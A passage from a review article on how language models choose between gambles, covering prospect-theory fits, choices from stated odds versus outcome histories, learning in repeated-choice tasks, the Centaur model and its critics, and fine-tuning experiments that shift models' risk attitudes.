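The exponents changed little when the odds were given in words instead of numbers, but λ and γ often changed a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B overweighted small chances when the odds were numbers and underweighted them when the odds were words. Words did not always make the fit worse. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B met the study's standards only with words, and Qwen2.5 32B met them only with numbers.

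Some of this instability may come from poorly matched substitutions. For Qwen2.5 32B, the study lists "somewhat likely" as the replacement for 10%, but the model treated that phrase like a 46% chance, or 32% after the researchers scaled each pair of odds to add up to 100%. Poor matches can't be the whole explanation, because the scaled odds for Qwen2.5 7B and 14B stayed within three percentage points of the originals and those models' parameters still shifted sharply. People also disagree about what "likely" means, so their parameters may be unstable too, but the study had no human group for comparison.

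The stable exponents are less informative than they look, because the study's error rule has no μ. In one pair, the safer gamble has an expected value of $39 and the riskier one $92.50. If all three parameters are 1, the formula gives the safer gamble a probability of e^(−53.5), less than 1 in 10²³, so a single slip would practically rule out expected value. To allow for slips, the fit has to shrink the difference in value, for example by lowering the exponent. An exponent of about 0.5 may therefore reflect inconsistent choices as well as risk aversion. The confidence intervals don't reflect this problem, because the researchers computed them by simulating choices from the fitted formula, which assumes that the formula is right.

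### A summary of choices or a lasting trait

Fitted parameters can still reveal differences that a count of gambles would miss. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models a gambling task that 747 people had done. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, but its fitted parameters showed less loss aversion and more consistent choices. Loss aversion fell from above the human level in GPT-3.5 to around 1 or below in GPT-4.1. However, the prompt asked for as many points as possible, so the newer models may have followed that instruction better.

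Researchers can also use the parameters to measure a prompt's effect. Ross and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to be averse to risk or losses barely changed its value function for gains, while a single worked example shifted it in the intended direction. For such comparisons, the parameters only need to summarize choices in one task, not describe anything lasting about the model.

The evidence for a lasting trait is much weaker. Qwen2.5 32B had an exponent of 0.60 in the study of verbal odds, even when the odds were given as numbers. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, tested a compressed version of the same model on gambles like Ross and colleagues' and found an exponent of 1.06 for gains, close to risk-neutral. The missing μ could account for part of the gap. But λ also changed within their experiment, from 1.54 with a neutral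 prompt to 0.80 when the model played a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly. For both names, the three estimates involving losses are exactly 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70, so the fitting procedure may have stopped at preset values instead of finding the best ones.

Asking models about feelings produces another value function. Marks and Vollberg had their models rate how winning or losing each amount would feel, from −50 to 50. When Gemini 3 Flash rated outcomes one at a time, it gave wins of £6 to £12 about 50 and losses of the same size about −25. Gains thus counted about twice as much as losses in its ratings, but almost equally in its choices. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes together, their ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts. Choices also always involve comparing outcomes, so Marks and Vollberg do not conclude that feelings and choices draw on separate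 values. Formulas based on the ratings did not reliably predict choices better than formulas based on money.

People's parameters vary between tasks as well. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reports that choices and valuations imply different degrees of risk aversion, and that the gap depends on the probabilities in the gambles. So it isn't unusual for a model's parameters to shift between tasks, but it does mean that an estimate from one task may not hold in another.

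*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines choices from ten established tasks to try to overcome the limits of any single one. Pooling helps separate parameters that one task would confound, but it assumes that the same preferences govern all ten tasks, which is the point in dispute. Researchers could test that assumption by estimating the parameters from some of the tasks and using them to predict a model's choices in the rest.

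## Stated odds compared with lists of past outcomes

Most of the gambles so far came with stated odds. Outside experiments, people usually have to judge the odds from past outcomes, as when a driver chooses between two routes to work, and they treat rare events differently than when the odds are stated. Language models working as agents also often have only a record of past results, so researchers have begun to test whether such a record changes the models' choices too.

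### How people choose from experience

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared the two situations in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Half of their 100 students read the payoffs and odds of each gamble. The other half saw two buttons, each of which drew outcomes from a different gamble. They could press the buttons as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing a gamble to play for real money. The table gives the share of students who chose the option with the higher expected value.

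| Higher expected value | Lower expected value | Read the odds | Sampled outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |
| Certain loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Certain loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |

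The first row is a version of Kahneman and Tversky's choice between 3,000 and 4,000, using smaller sums. Its rare event is the 20% chance of getting nothing. Most students who read the odds avoided that risk, while most who sampled accepted it. In every row, students who sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less to them than to students who read the odds. Prospect theory, with weights estimated from stated odds, predicts that people will give rare events too much weight.

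The first two rows also form a common-ratio pair. Students who read the odds moved from the safer option to the riskier one, as in the original experiment, while students who sampled moved the other way. But each share comes from only 25 students, and the difference between the groups in the second row is not statistically significant.

One explanation is that people draw too few outcomes to learn about rare events. The median student drew 15 times, about seven times from each option. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble with a 10% chance of 32 has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32, since 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. In the experiment, 18 of 25 students never saw it. Including those 18, 19 students saw it in less than 10% of their draws from that gamble, and only one of them chose the gamble, compared with four of the other six.

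A longer sample only partly solves the problem. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize, about 285 will see the prize exactly twice, which matches the true odds. About 392 will see it once or never, and about 323 will see it more than twice. More people will therefore underestimate the odds than overestimate them.

Hertwig and colleagues also found that recent draws influenced choices more than earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, while those in the first half predicted only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the latest few outcomes, so giving more weight to recent draws reduces its influence even on someone who has sampled for a long time.

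Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error accounts for the difference, so prospect theory might still describe how people weigh the outcomes they have seen. Barron and Ursino argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. Researchers can avoid part of this dispute by showing everyone a complete list of past outcomes, so nobody can stop looking too early.

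### Three pairs of gambles, 324 questions

Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik used such lists in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, whose title refers to the gap between choices from a description and choices from a history. They tested 20 models and 360 people in the United States. Six of the 20 were partly trained versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models, so the sample contains fewer independent systems than the number suggests. All of the questions came from three pairs of gambles:

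| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The pairs resemble classic problems but do not copy them, which makes it harder for a model to recall a published answer. Ge and colleagues posed each pair once with gains and once with losses, which gave six questions with stated odds. They then replaced the odds with lists of outcomes drawn at random from the same gambles. They made eight such versions of each question, four with 20 outcomes per option and four with 100, which added 48 questions.

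The study asked every question with the options in both orders and with three answer formats: a letter alone, a letter with a one-sentence explanation, and a letter with a brief mathematical explanation. Each model received 324 questions, each asked ten times at temperature 1. These questions present very few distinct choices in many different ways.

### Reasoning and conversational models

To compare two choosers, Ge and colleagues calculated how often each took a given option in every question, then correlated these shares. The leading models fell into two groups. One contained the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other contained GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaved as what the study calls conversational models, which developers train mainly to reply directly. The correlation was above 0.8 for two models from the same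 group and usually about 0.6 or less for two from different groups.

The reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary chooser who always maximizes expected value, while the conversational models' choices correlated at less than 0.5. Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models were further away. So the conversational models departed from expected value, but mostly not in the ways people did.

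People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of the expected-value maximizer. Ge and colleagues think this is probably because they selected gambles on which people tend not to maximize expected value. With easier gambles, people and reasoning models might have made much more similar choices.

Two choosers' answers can be highly correlated even if the choosers often disagree. A model that took the better option in only 55% of its answers to every question would correlate perfectly with the expected-value maximizer, because its share of choices for a given option would rise and fall with the maximizer's. The reasoning models took the better option more often than that, and they gave nearly the same answer each time. The split between reasoning and conversational models remained when the wording changed. Across eight of the models and three different opening sentences, the average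 correlation was 0.91 between reasoning models and 0.31 between a reasoning model and a conversational one.

Conversational models often changed their choice when the options swapped places, but reasoning models rarely did. Ge and colleagues also report that switching between gains and losses disturbed the conversational models more than it disturbed people. This second result is hard to interpret, partly because winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so switching between them does not produce a framing effect like the one in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The study's measure also treats a chooser as consistent if she reverses her choice when gains become losses. She gets a perfect score if she takes the sure 3,500 but gambles to avoid the sure loss, even though this is the reflection effect. Taking the sure option both times scores zero, although expected utility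 theory allows caution in both cases.

A group of people who split evenly in both versions would also get a perfect score. The human group was much less decisive than the models, so its apparent consistency may partly come from averaging over people who disagree.

### What changed when lists replaced the odds

When given lists of past outcomes instead of stated odds, all seven leading models chose less like an expected-value maximizer and more like people. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Among the open models, even those trained for reasoning shifted a good deal, though models with about 30 billion parameters stayed closer to the expected-value maximizer than those with 7 billion.

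A model is sometimes right to change its choice when it sees a list of outcomes instead of the odds, because a random list may not match the odds behind it. In the first pair, A's expected value is higher by only 0.36. If the lists have 20 outcomes each, B will have the higher average almost half the time. In the third pair, the worse option will have the higher average about 40% of the time. A model that calculates from the lists should therefore often disagree with one that reads the odds. The reasoning models stayed close to the expected-value maximizer, so its choices were very probably calculated from the lists too. If so, the conversational models shifted more because they failed to use the outcomes they were shown.

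The difficulty with lists is probably that the model has to count. With "80% chance of 5,000" it needs one multiplication, but with a list it must first work out how often each payoff occurs. A conversational model that has to answer with a single letter has no room to do this in writing. The length of the lists is not the obstacle, since even 100 outcomes per option take up a tiny part of the text these models can handle, and many models came closer to maximizing expected value with 100 outcomes than with 20.

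Asking for one sentence of explanation brought most models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often took them further away again. The prompt asked for a letter and an explanation, so a model that wrote the letter first made its choice before writing out the mathematics. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether explaining first would have worked better.

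People's choices shifted in the opposite direction from the models', moving closer to expected value with lists than with stated odds. This probably explains why the reasoning models seemed more human with lists. In the 2004 experiment, by contrast, an average of 51% of the students who read the odds chose the option with the higher expected value, compared with 41% of those who sampled outcomes. Those students saw only short samples, and the scoring used the true odds instead of the outcomes they had seen. Giving people a complete list and scoring their choices by it avoids both problems.

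### Mathematical training or time to work

Several open models come in a conversational and a reasoning version that share much of their training. Ge and colleagues compared the two versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 30B and OLMo 3 7B. In each case, the version trained for mathematical reasoning was closer to the expected-value maximizer. They concluded that this training is a key difference between the two groups.

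OLMo's developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of its later training. The first stage uses examples of good answers, the second uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the third uses reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. With stated odds, the gap between the two versions was already there after the first stage, and the later stages changed little. With lists, the second stage may have mattered more. At that stage, the estimated consistency of the small reasoning version's choices between gains rose from about 22 to 1,000, the highest value the fit allowed.

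OLMo also complicates the conclusion about mathematical training. Its developers started the conversational 7B version from the reasoning version as it stood after the first stage, so it had already received some training in reasoning, yet it chose like the other conversational models. Reasoning versions usually work through a problem at length before they answer, and this may be what affects their choices. *Sparks of Rationality* found that switching thinking on made choices follow expected value more closely, which fits this explanation. To separate the effect of training from the effect of working through the problem, researchers would need to stop a reasoning model from working through it and let a conversational model do so before choosing.

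### Two curves for the same people

Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices, but warn against treating the results as precise estimates. No question mixed gains with losses, so they used two sets of equations. One has a parameter for loss aversion, and the other has separate consistency parameters for gains and losses.

For people who read the odds, the exponent of the value function was 0.04 with the first set and 0.87 with the second. Winning 5,000 is worth 36% more than winning 3,500 at an exponent of 0.87, but only 1.4% more at 0.04, where the size of a prize hardly matters. Yet the average squared error was 0.004 in both cases. The second set tracked differences between questions somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.67, but even so, the 95% interval for people's exponent runs from 0.32 to 3.59, which includes both strong risk aversion and strong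 risk-seeking.

The intervals for models can look more precise without being more reliable. For GPT-5.1 with stated odds, the second set of equations gives an exponent of 0.87 and a 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35, which does not contain the estimate. Apparently, very different curves can fit the same few answers. Ge and colleagues found the division between reasoning and conversational models directly in the choices, so it does not depend on these curves.

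### Choosing again after each result

In many real situations, a chooser learns by acting, seeing the result and acting again, rather than by reading a list of past outcomes. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested this kind of learning in GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people. Each participant chose between the same two options 100 times without knowing the odds, and saw after every round what both options had paid. The researchers ran each model in two formats, one that presented the history as an ordinary conversation and one that also summarized all past rounds in every new prompt.

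The table gives the share of choices that went to option B, with the range across the two models and two formats.

| Option A | Option B | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 90% chance of 1, 10% chance of −10 | 74–90% | 71% |
| Always 0 | 90% chance of −1, 10% chance of 10 | 14–49% | 28% |
| 50% chance of 6 | 8 whenever A pays 6 | 59–96% | 91% |
| 50% chance of 6 | 9 whenever A pays nothing | 50–61% | 65% |

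Models and people mostly chose B in the first row, where it loses 0.1 a round on average, and mostly avoided it in the second, where it gains 0.1. Both groups chose as if they underweighted the rare event, like the students who sampled outcomes in 2004. Both also found the best option more easily in the third row, where B never pays less than A, than in the fourth.

The order of the choices shows that the models reached this result differently from people. On average, the models chose whichever option had paid more in the previous round 78% to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people. A player who always does this will choose B about 90% of the time in the first row and 10% in the second. The player appears to underweight the rare event but has not estimated its probability. The models still favored the option that had just paid more when every prompt contained the full history, from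 which they could have calculated the averages.

After B produced its rare result, the models reacted strongly in the next round and had almost returned to normal by the one after. People's reaction was weakest three rounds later and then grew again, which Horowitz and Plonsky attribute to a search for patterns. Surprises also made people more likely to switch, even to an option that had just done badly. In the first task, people who had just chosen A moved to B 58% of the time after seeing B lose 10 and 48% of the time after seeing it win 1, a pattern none of the models showed.

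A third kind of behaviour is also hard to see from an average. In the conversation format, 92% of GPT-4o mini's choices in the second task fit a simple rule of repeating a choice that paid something positive and otherwise switching. Option A always pays 0 and B usually loses 1, so a player following this rule switches almost every round and chooses B about half the time, whatever the rare prize is worth. GPT-4o mini chose B 49% of the time, which looks like the mildest bias of any model if only the averages are compared.

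### Newer models that switch too little

Newer models have shown almost the opposite habit in other tasks. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had models choose between two imaginary planets for 250 rounds, winning or losing 100 coins each time. At times one planet had an 80% chance of a win and the other 20%, and at other times both had 50%. They warned the models in the prompt that the better planet might change, but did not tell them when. The table gives results for the version where the changes followed a random order, with reference data for people.

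| Chooser | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old choice after a reversal | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

All three models almost always repeated a choice that had won. Staying with a choice after a single loss can be sensible, since even the better planet loses one round in five, but staying for ten rounds after the odds have reversed is harder to justify. This problem is barely visible in the total number of wins, because a player who chose at random would win about 125 times. Gemini won nearly as often as people did, though it adapted much more slowly, and DeepSeek did worse than random choice.

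*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found similar behaviour where the odds never changed. When two options each gave a reward about a quarter of the time, models almost always tried the same one first and then stayed with it. At temperature 0, they switched after only 3% to 9% of losses. This didn't reduce their expected reward, because the options were equally good, but it means that an arbitrary label could determine a long series of choices.

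Two differences between the studies might explain why Horowitz and Plonsky's models followed the latest result so closely while Wang and colleagues' models largely ignored losses. Horowitz and Plonsky showed what both options had paid, so their models could see which had paid more in every round without a tie. Wang and colleagues showed only the result of the chosen option, so after a loss their models could not tell whether the other planet would have paid. The studies also used different generations of models. Giving the same models both kinds of feedback would show which difference matters.

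### Collecting evidence and using it

A chooser who learns from results has to both collect useful evidence and interpret it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated these two skills. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time, and the others showed red 50% of the time. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with certain buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then had to name the biased one. The presses earned nothing, so only the final answer counted.

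The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded in about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. To separate errors in collecting evidence from errors in drawing conclusions, the researchers calculated how often each player would have succeeded by drawing the best conclusion from the evidence collected. Across eight models, more reasoning reduced the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the losses from poor evidence collection by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at collecting evidence.

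Ge and colleagues' lists test only the first of these skills, because the researchers supply all the evidence. The reasoning models did well with lists, but this does not show that they would choose well if they had to find out the odds themselves.

In practice, an AI agent may have both a summary of past results and notes it wrote after individual results. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 recent models a routine task, such as sending invoices, and a choice of two tools. A log summarized at least 180 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The models were then told that the better tool had just failed by chance. When their memory also held an irrelevant note, they chose the worse tool in only 0.4% of cases. For these models, one recent failure therefore rarely outweighed a long record, at least when the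 log already summarized that record.

The rate rose to 11.6% when the note was a lesson that the same model had written about the failure, although the lesson contained no new evidence. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log had no information about whether failures were independent, and 4 points when it included a statement that they were. Switching may be reasonable in the first case, since a recent failure could mean that the tool has developed a fault, but in the second the worse tool is clearly the wrong choice. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, were clearly affected, while Nakayashiki could rule out an effect of 10 points or more for the three Claude and two GPT models. The overall rate fell to 7.5% when the models were told to judge, before writing the lesson, whether the original decision had been sound.

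## Experiments that change a model's training

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, offered 30 language models an imaginary $10 and asked each how much it would stake on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The average stakes ranged from $0.71 to the full $10. But the models differed in size, training text and much else, so the comparison can't show why some staked more than others. Even the reasoning and conversational versions of OLMo 3 differ in more than one way. To isolate a cause, researchers have to change one part of a model's training and compare its choices with and without the change.

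### A model that learned only arithmetic

In an early experiment of this kind, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths trained a small language model from scratch on a million equations (*Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, 2024). A typical equation was 0.5 × 100 = 50, the kind of calculation that gives a gamble's expected value. The training data contained no English sentences or human choices, so the model could not have memorized how people answer Kahneman and Tversky's problems.

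The researchers kept the model's design the same and varied the equations. In the realistic version, the probabilities were distributed like those that people describe in English, and about 60% of them were within ten percentage points of 0 or 100%. The amounts were distributed like payments from British bank accounts, where small sums are much more common than large ones. In the uniform version, all probabilities and all amounts up to 300 were equally common. Each version also had a copy in which about half of the answers had the wrong sign.

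Zhu and colleagues gave this model the sum for each option and recorded its internal representation, a list of 320 numbers. The model does not choose between gambles itself, so they fitted a regression that predicts from these numbers how many people chose each option. The table shows how much of the variance in a large set of human choices each method explained. The last column comes from a separate analysis that scored predictions only on choices left out of the fitting.

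| Basis of the prediction | Choices used for fitting | Choices left out |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, realistic numbers | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic model, uniform numbers | 69.3% | 56.4% |
| Arithmetic model, realistic numbers, spoiled answers | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| Same model without training | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, internal representation | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | not reported |
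| Network trained on human choices | 82.7% | 62.3% |

The arithmetic model's lead over prospect theory is probably smaller than it appears in the first column. A regression with hundreds of inputs can fit noise in the data, while prospect theory has only a few parameters and should predict new choices almost as well as the ones it was fitted to. If prospect theory scored the same 51.5% on new choices, the arithmetic model would lead by about six points instead of nineteen. That would still be a good result for a model trained without human data, and the arithmetic model is within five points of the network trained directly on people's choices.

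Realistic numbers improved predictions on the held-out choices by only 1.3 points, while corrupting the answers worsened them by 19 points. Correct arithmetic therefore mattered far more to the predictions than realistic numbers did. The realistic numbers had a clearer effect on the internal representation. When Zhu and colleagues compressed it to one dimension, probabilities near 50% lay close together and those near 0 or 100% lay further apart. This is the shape of prospect theory's weighting function, and the best-fitting γ was 0.58, close to the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people. The models trained on uniform numbers showed less of this distortion.

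Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may depart from expected value mainly because they miscalculate, which resembles Oprea's explanation of the classic results. But their model made few such errors, giving the correct answer an average probability of 98% on new realistic sums. The human pattern appears only when the regression fits the model's internal representation to people's choices. With this step, Llama 3's internal representation explained 66% of the variance in human choices, whereas its own choices between the same gambles explained only 14%.

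### Centaur and its critics

Marcel Binz and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2025 and trained a model on as much human behaviour as they could collect. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, kept its existing parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. The training data, called Psych-101, are transcripts of individual people's sessions in 160 psychology experiments, including choices between gambles and tests of memory. They contain 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, was trained to predict each choice from everything before it in the transcript, so its prediction about a gamble can draw on the person's earlier choices as well as the odds.

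Centaur predicted the behaviour of people outside its training data better than psychological models built for the individual tasks. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) accepts this but denies that it brings psychology closer to a theory of the mind. A theory proposes a mechanism, and the mechanism rules some behaviour out. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could probably learn that pattern as readily as it learns real forgetting if the pattern were in its training data. Prospect theory explains why most people take a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, whereas Centaur only predicts that they will.

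Binz and colleagues defend Centaur by pointing to its range. They see a model that can predict and simulate behaviour in any domain as a crucial step towards a unified theory. They also reported that Centaur handled some tasks unlike those it was trained on, and that its internal activity became more like human brain activity after fine-tuning. According to Orr and colleagues, an early draft called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but the published article uses the phrase only in its conclusion and makes no strong claim.

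Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reply that activity in a model and a person can be similar simply because both face the same task. They also tested other language models on a learning task important to the case for Centaur. These models were not fine-tuned on the task and only had access to information about its structure, yet some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. If very different systems can match human behaviour equally well, the match is poor evidence that any of them works as people do.

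A much smaller model can also match Centaur's accuracy. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned a typical probability of 48% to the option a person chose. Afterwards it assigned 59%, the same as the researchers' reproduction of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times larger. The largest Qwen3 model reached only 60%.

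Model size mattered more in 18 experiments that were not in the training data. In these experiments, the typical probability ranged from 36% to 45% among the eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare most directly, and larger models did better. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without this training, whereas all fourteen did on the familiar experiments. Much of what the models learned was therefore specific to the kinds of experiment they had seen.

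Other critics suspect that such models mostly continue patterns in a person's earlier choices and ignore the task. Oh and Gobet tested this by removing parts of the prompts in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. They did worse than guessing when the prompts kept only minimal instructions and vague placeholders such as "some points" replaced the details of the options and results. So the models do use the content of the task, but the drop probably overstates how much they rely on it. A model that merely lacked information should do no worse than guessing, so the altered prompts may also have confused models that had never seen text in that form.

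Oh and Gobet agree that these models don't explain behaviour, but they propose another use for them. People's choices are partly random, so no theory can predict them perfectly. A model trained on large amounts of data gives an estimate of how much is predictable, and comparing a theory with the model shows where the theory falls short. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues did this with a network trained on about 13,000 problems involving gambles and found regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

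### Training to a set level of risk aversion

Centaur's training teaches a model to predict what people will do. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster instead tried to give a model a particular attitude to risk. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two targets for β, which measures risk aversion in their formula for the value of a portfolio. One target was 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and the other was 0.0045. The untuned model's β was 0.0091, so both targets required it to become less risk-averse.

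For each pair of portfolios A and B, they calculated the log-odds with which an investor with the target attitude would choose A,

κ × (V_A − V_B),

where V is a portfolio's value under the target β and κ controls how decisive the investor is. The training then adjusted the model to shrink the squared difference between these log-odds and its own. Consider the earlier choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%. With β at 0.0001, the portfolios are worth 4.99 and 9.90. If κ is 1, the model should learn to choose the riskier one about 99% of the time. With β at 0.0045, the values are 4.4 and 5.5, so it should still prefer the riskier portfolio but less firmly. The untuned model's β gives values of 3.9 and 0.9, which favour the safer one.

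On new pairs of portfolios, the two tuned models had β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456, very close to the targets. The training also changed how much an irrelevant third portfolio affected the models' choices. When Buchanan and Foster trained only on the target log-odds, the score for ignoring such a portfolio fell from 0.92 in the untuned model to 0.59 for the more cautious target and 0.36 for the nearly neutral one. The scores rose to 0.80 and 0.95 after they added penalties for inconsistent answers and, for the nearly neutral model, made some other changes. Training a model towards an attitude can make its choices less coherent unless the training also rewards coherence.

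Buchanan and Foster tested the new attitudes only on more portfolios of the same kind. They leave open whether the attitudes would carry over to other economic decisions or persist when a model reasons at length. Wording may also affect the results, since a more compact prompt had made even the untuned model almost risk-neutral. A convincing test would give the tuned models reworded portfolios and a price list of ordinary gambles.

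### From statements about risk to choices

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether training on one task carried over to another. They trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B to adopt the risk attitude that suited a described person, using pairs of statements and no choices between gambles. For someone labelled risk-seeking, the model learned to prefer "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles" to a statement about preferring lower risks. The researchers then described new people to the models, had them choose between gambles and lists of sure amounts, and estimated prospect theory's parameters from those choices.

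The exponent for gains barely changed. After training, Llama's average was 1.2133 for people described as risk-seeking about both gains and losses, and 1.2116 for those described as cautious about both. With undistorted probabilities, an even chance of $100 would be worth $56.48 to the risk-seeking group and $56.43 to the cautious group. OLMo's exponents differed even less. So for gains, the models learned to prefer the right statements without making noticeably different choices.

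The parameters for losses moved further. For the boldest group, Llama's λ fell from 0.42 to 0.16 and its exponent for losses rose from 1.14 to 1.24. Liu and colleagues interpret both changes as a greater willingness to risk losses. A lower λ does imply more willingness to take gambles that mix gains and losses, but in prospect theory a higher exponent for losses implies more caution when every outcome is a loss. At 1.24, an even chance of losing $100 is as bad as a sure loss of $57, compared with $45 at the human estimate of 0.88. Because the two changes have opposite effects on risk-taking, they are weak evidence that the models acquired the intended attitude.

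Another language model wrote the 400 descriptions used in training, and a model then judged whether each person described seemed risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. These judgments served as the training targets, so despite the article's title, the targets did not come from measurements of real people. Llama called 94.5% of the women risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. Studies of people find women more cautious on average, but a gap this wide looks more like a stereotype. A model that learned these labels perfectly could still misjudge a particular user.

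### Ethical training and caution

Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, without setting a target for how much risk they should take. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether such training changes attitudes to risk anyway. They fine-tuned four copies of one version of the open model Mistral 7B on conversations that contrast good and bad answers, for example refusing or agreeing to explain how to build a bomb. Three of the copies each learned from a set of examples about one trait (harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty), and the fourth learned from all three sets. Each set had only about 45 training examples.

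Before this training, the model staked an average of $6.98 of the $10. The harmless copy staked $5 every time, the helpful copy $4.98 on average, and the copy trained on all three sets $1.82. That last copy also called itself risk-averse in about 98% of its answers. Even when told to be risk-loving, it still staked less than the other copies.

The amount a model stakes is a poor measure of its risk aversion, because the bet neither gains nor loses money on average. A risk-neutral chooser has no reason to prefer one stake over another, and even a slightly risk-averse one should stake nothing. Staking $5 every time looks more like a habit of splitting the money in half than a moderate dislike of risk.

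In a second task, which offered a reward for taking risk, the models divided money between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and US government bonds, after seeing the average past return and standard deviation of each. With figures from outside recessions, the untuned model put 54% into shares and the copy trained on all three sets put in 35%. With figures from recessions, the untuned model put in 43% and the trained copy 4%. The gap is much larger in the recession case, but it is weaker evidence about attitudes to risk. Share prices fell in the recessions covered, so an investor who expected those returns to continue should avoid shares whatever her attitude to risk.

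Ouyang and colleagues also had the models read transcripts in which company managers discuss their results, and then predict whether the company would invest more. Scores ran from −1 for a large decrease to 1 for a large increase. The untuned model averaged 0.124, and the copy trained on all three sets averaged 0.001. The researchers call such forecasts overly cautious, but answering that the text contains no relevant information also scores zero, so the copy may have stopped making predictions rather than become pessimistic.

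The evidence that this model became more cautious is fairly good, because the shift appeared in its description of itself and in both investment tasks. The evidence that training on ethics caused the shift is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a copy on a similar number of ordinary conversations, whereas Oh and Gobet included controls trained on other kinds of data. Without such a control, Ouyang and colleagues cannot rule out that any short course of fine-tuning might have had some effect. The copy trained on all three aims changed most, but it also had three times as many examples as the others, which could explain its larger shift. Each copy came from a single training run, and asking it the same question 100 times does not show whether a second training run would give the same result.

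Commercial models go through far more training of this kind during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, which found that post-training makes models behave less like people, whatever their size or family. This counts against Bini and colleagues' conjecture that training on people's ratings makes models' preferences more human, though the 2026 study covered behaviour in general, not only attitudes to risk. Extensive post-training also does not always leave a model cautious. GPT-5.6 has presumably had much more of it than Ouyang and colleagues' Mistral, yet it was almost exactly risk-neutral in Mikaelson and colleagues' price list for Tokens.

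## Whether choices between gambles predict choices in realistic situations

GPT-5.6's risk neutrality about Tokens would matter more to users if it predicted how the model would manage a pension fund. Economists have long had the same problem with experiments on people, because someone who makes cautious choices in a laboratory may still drive recklessly.

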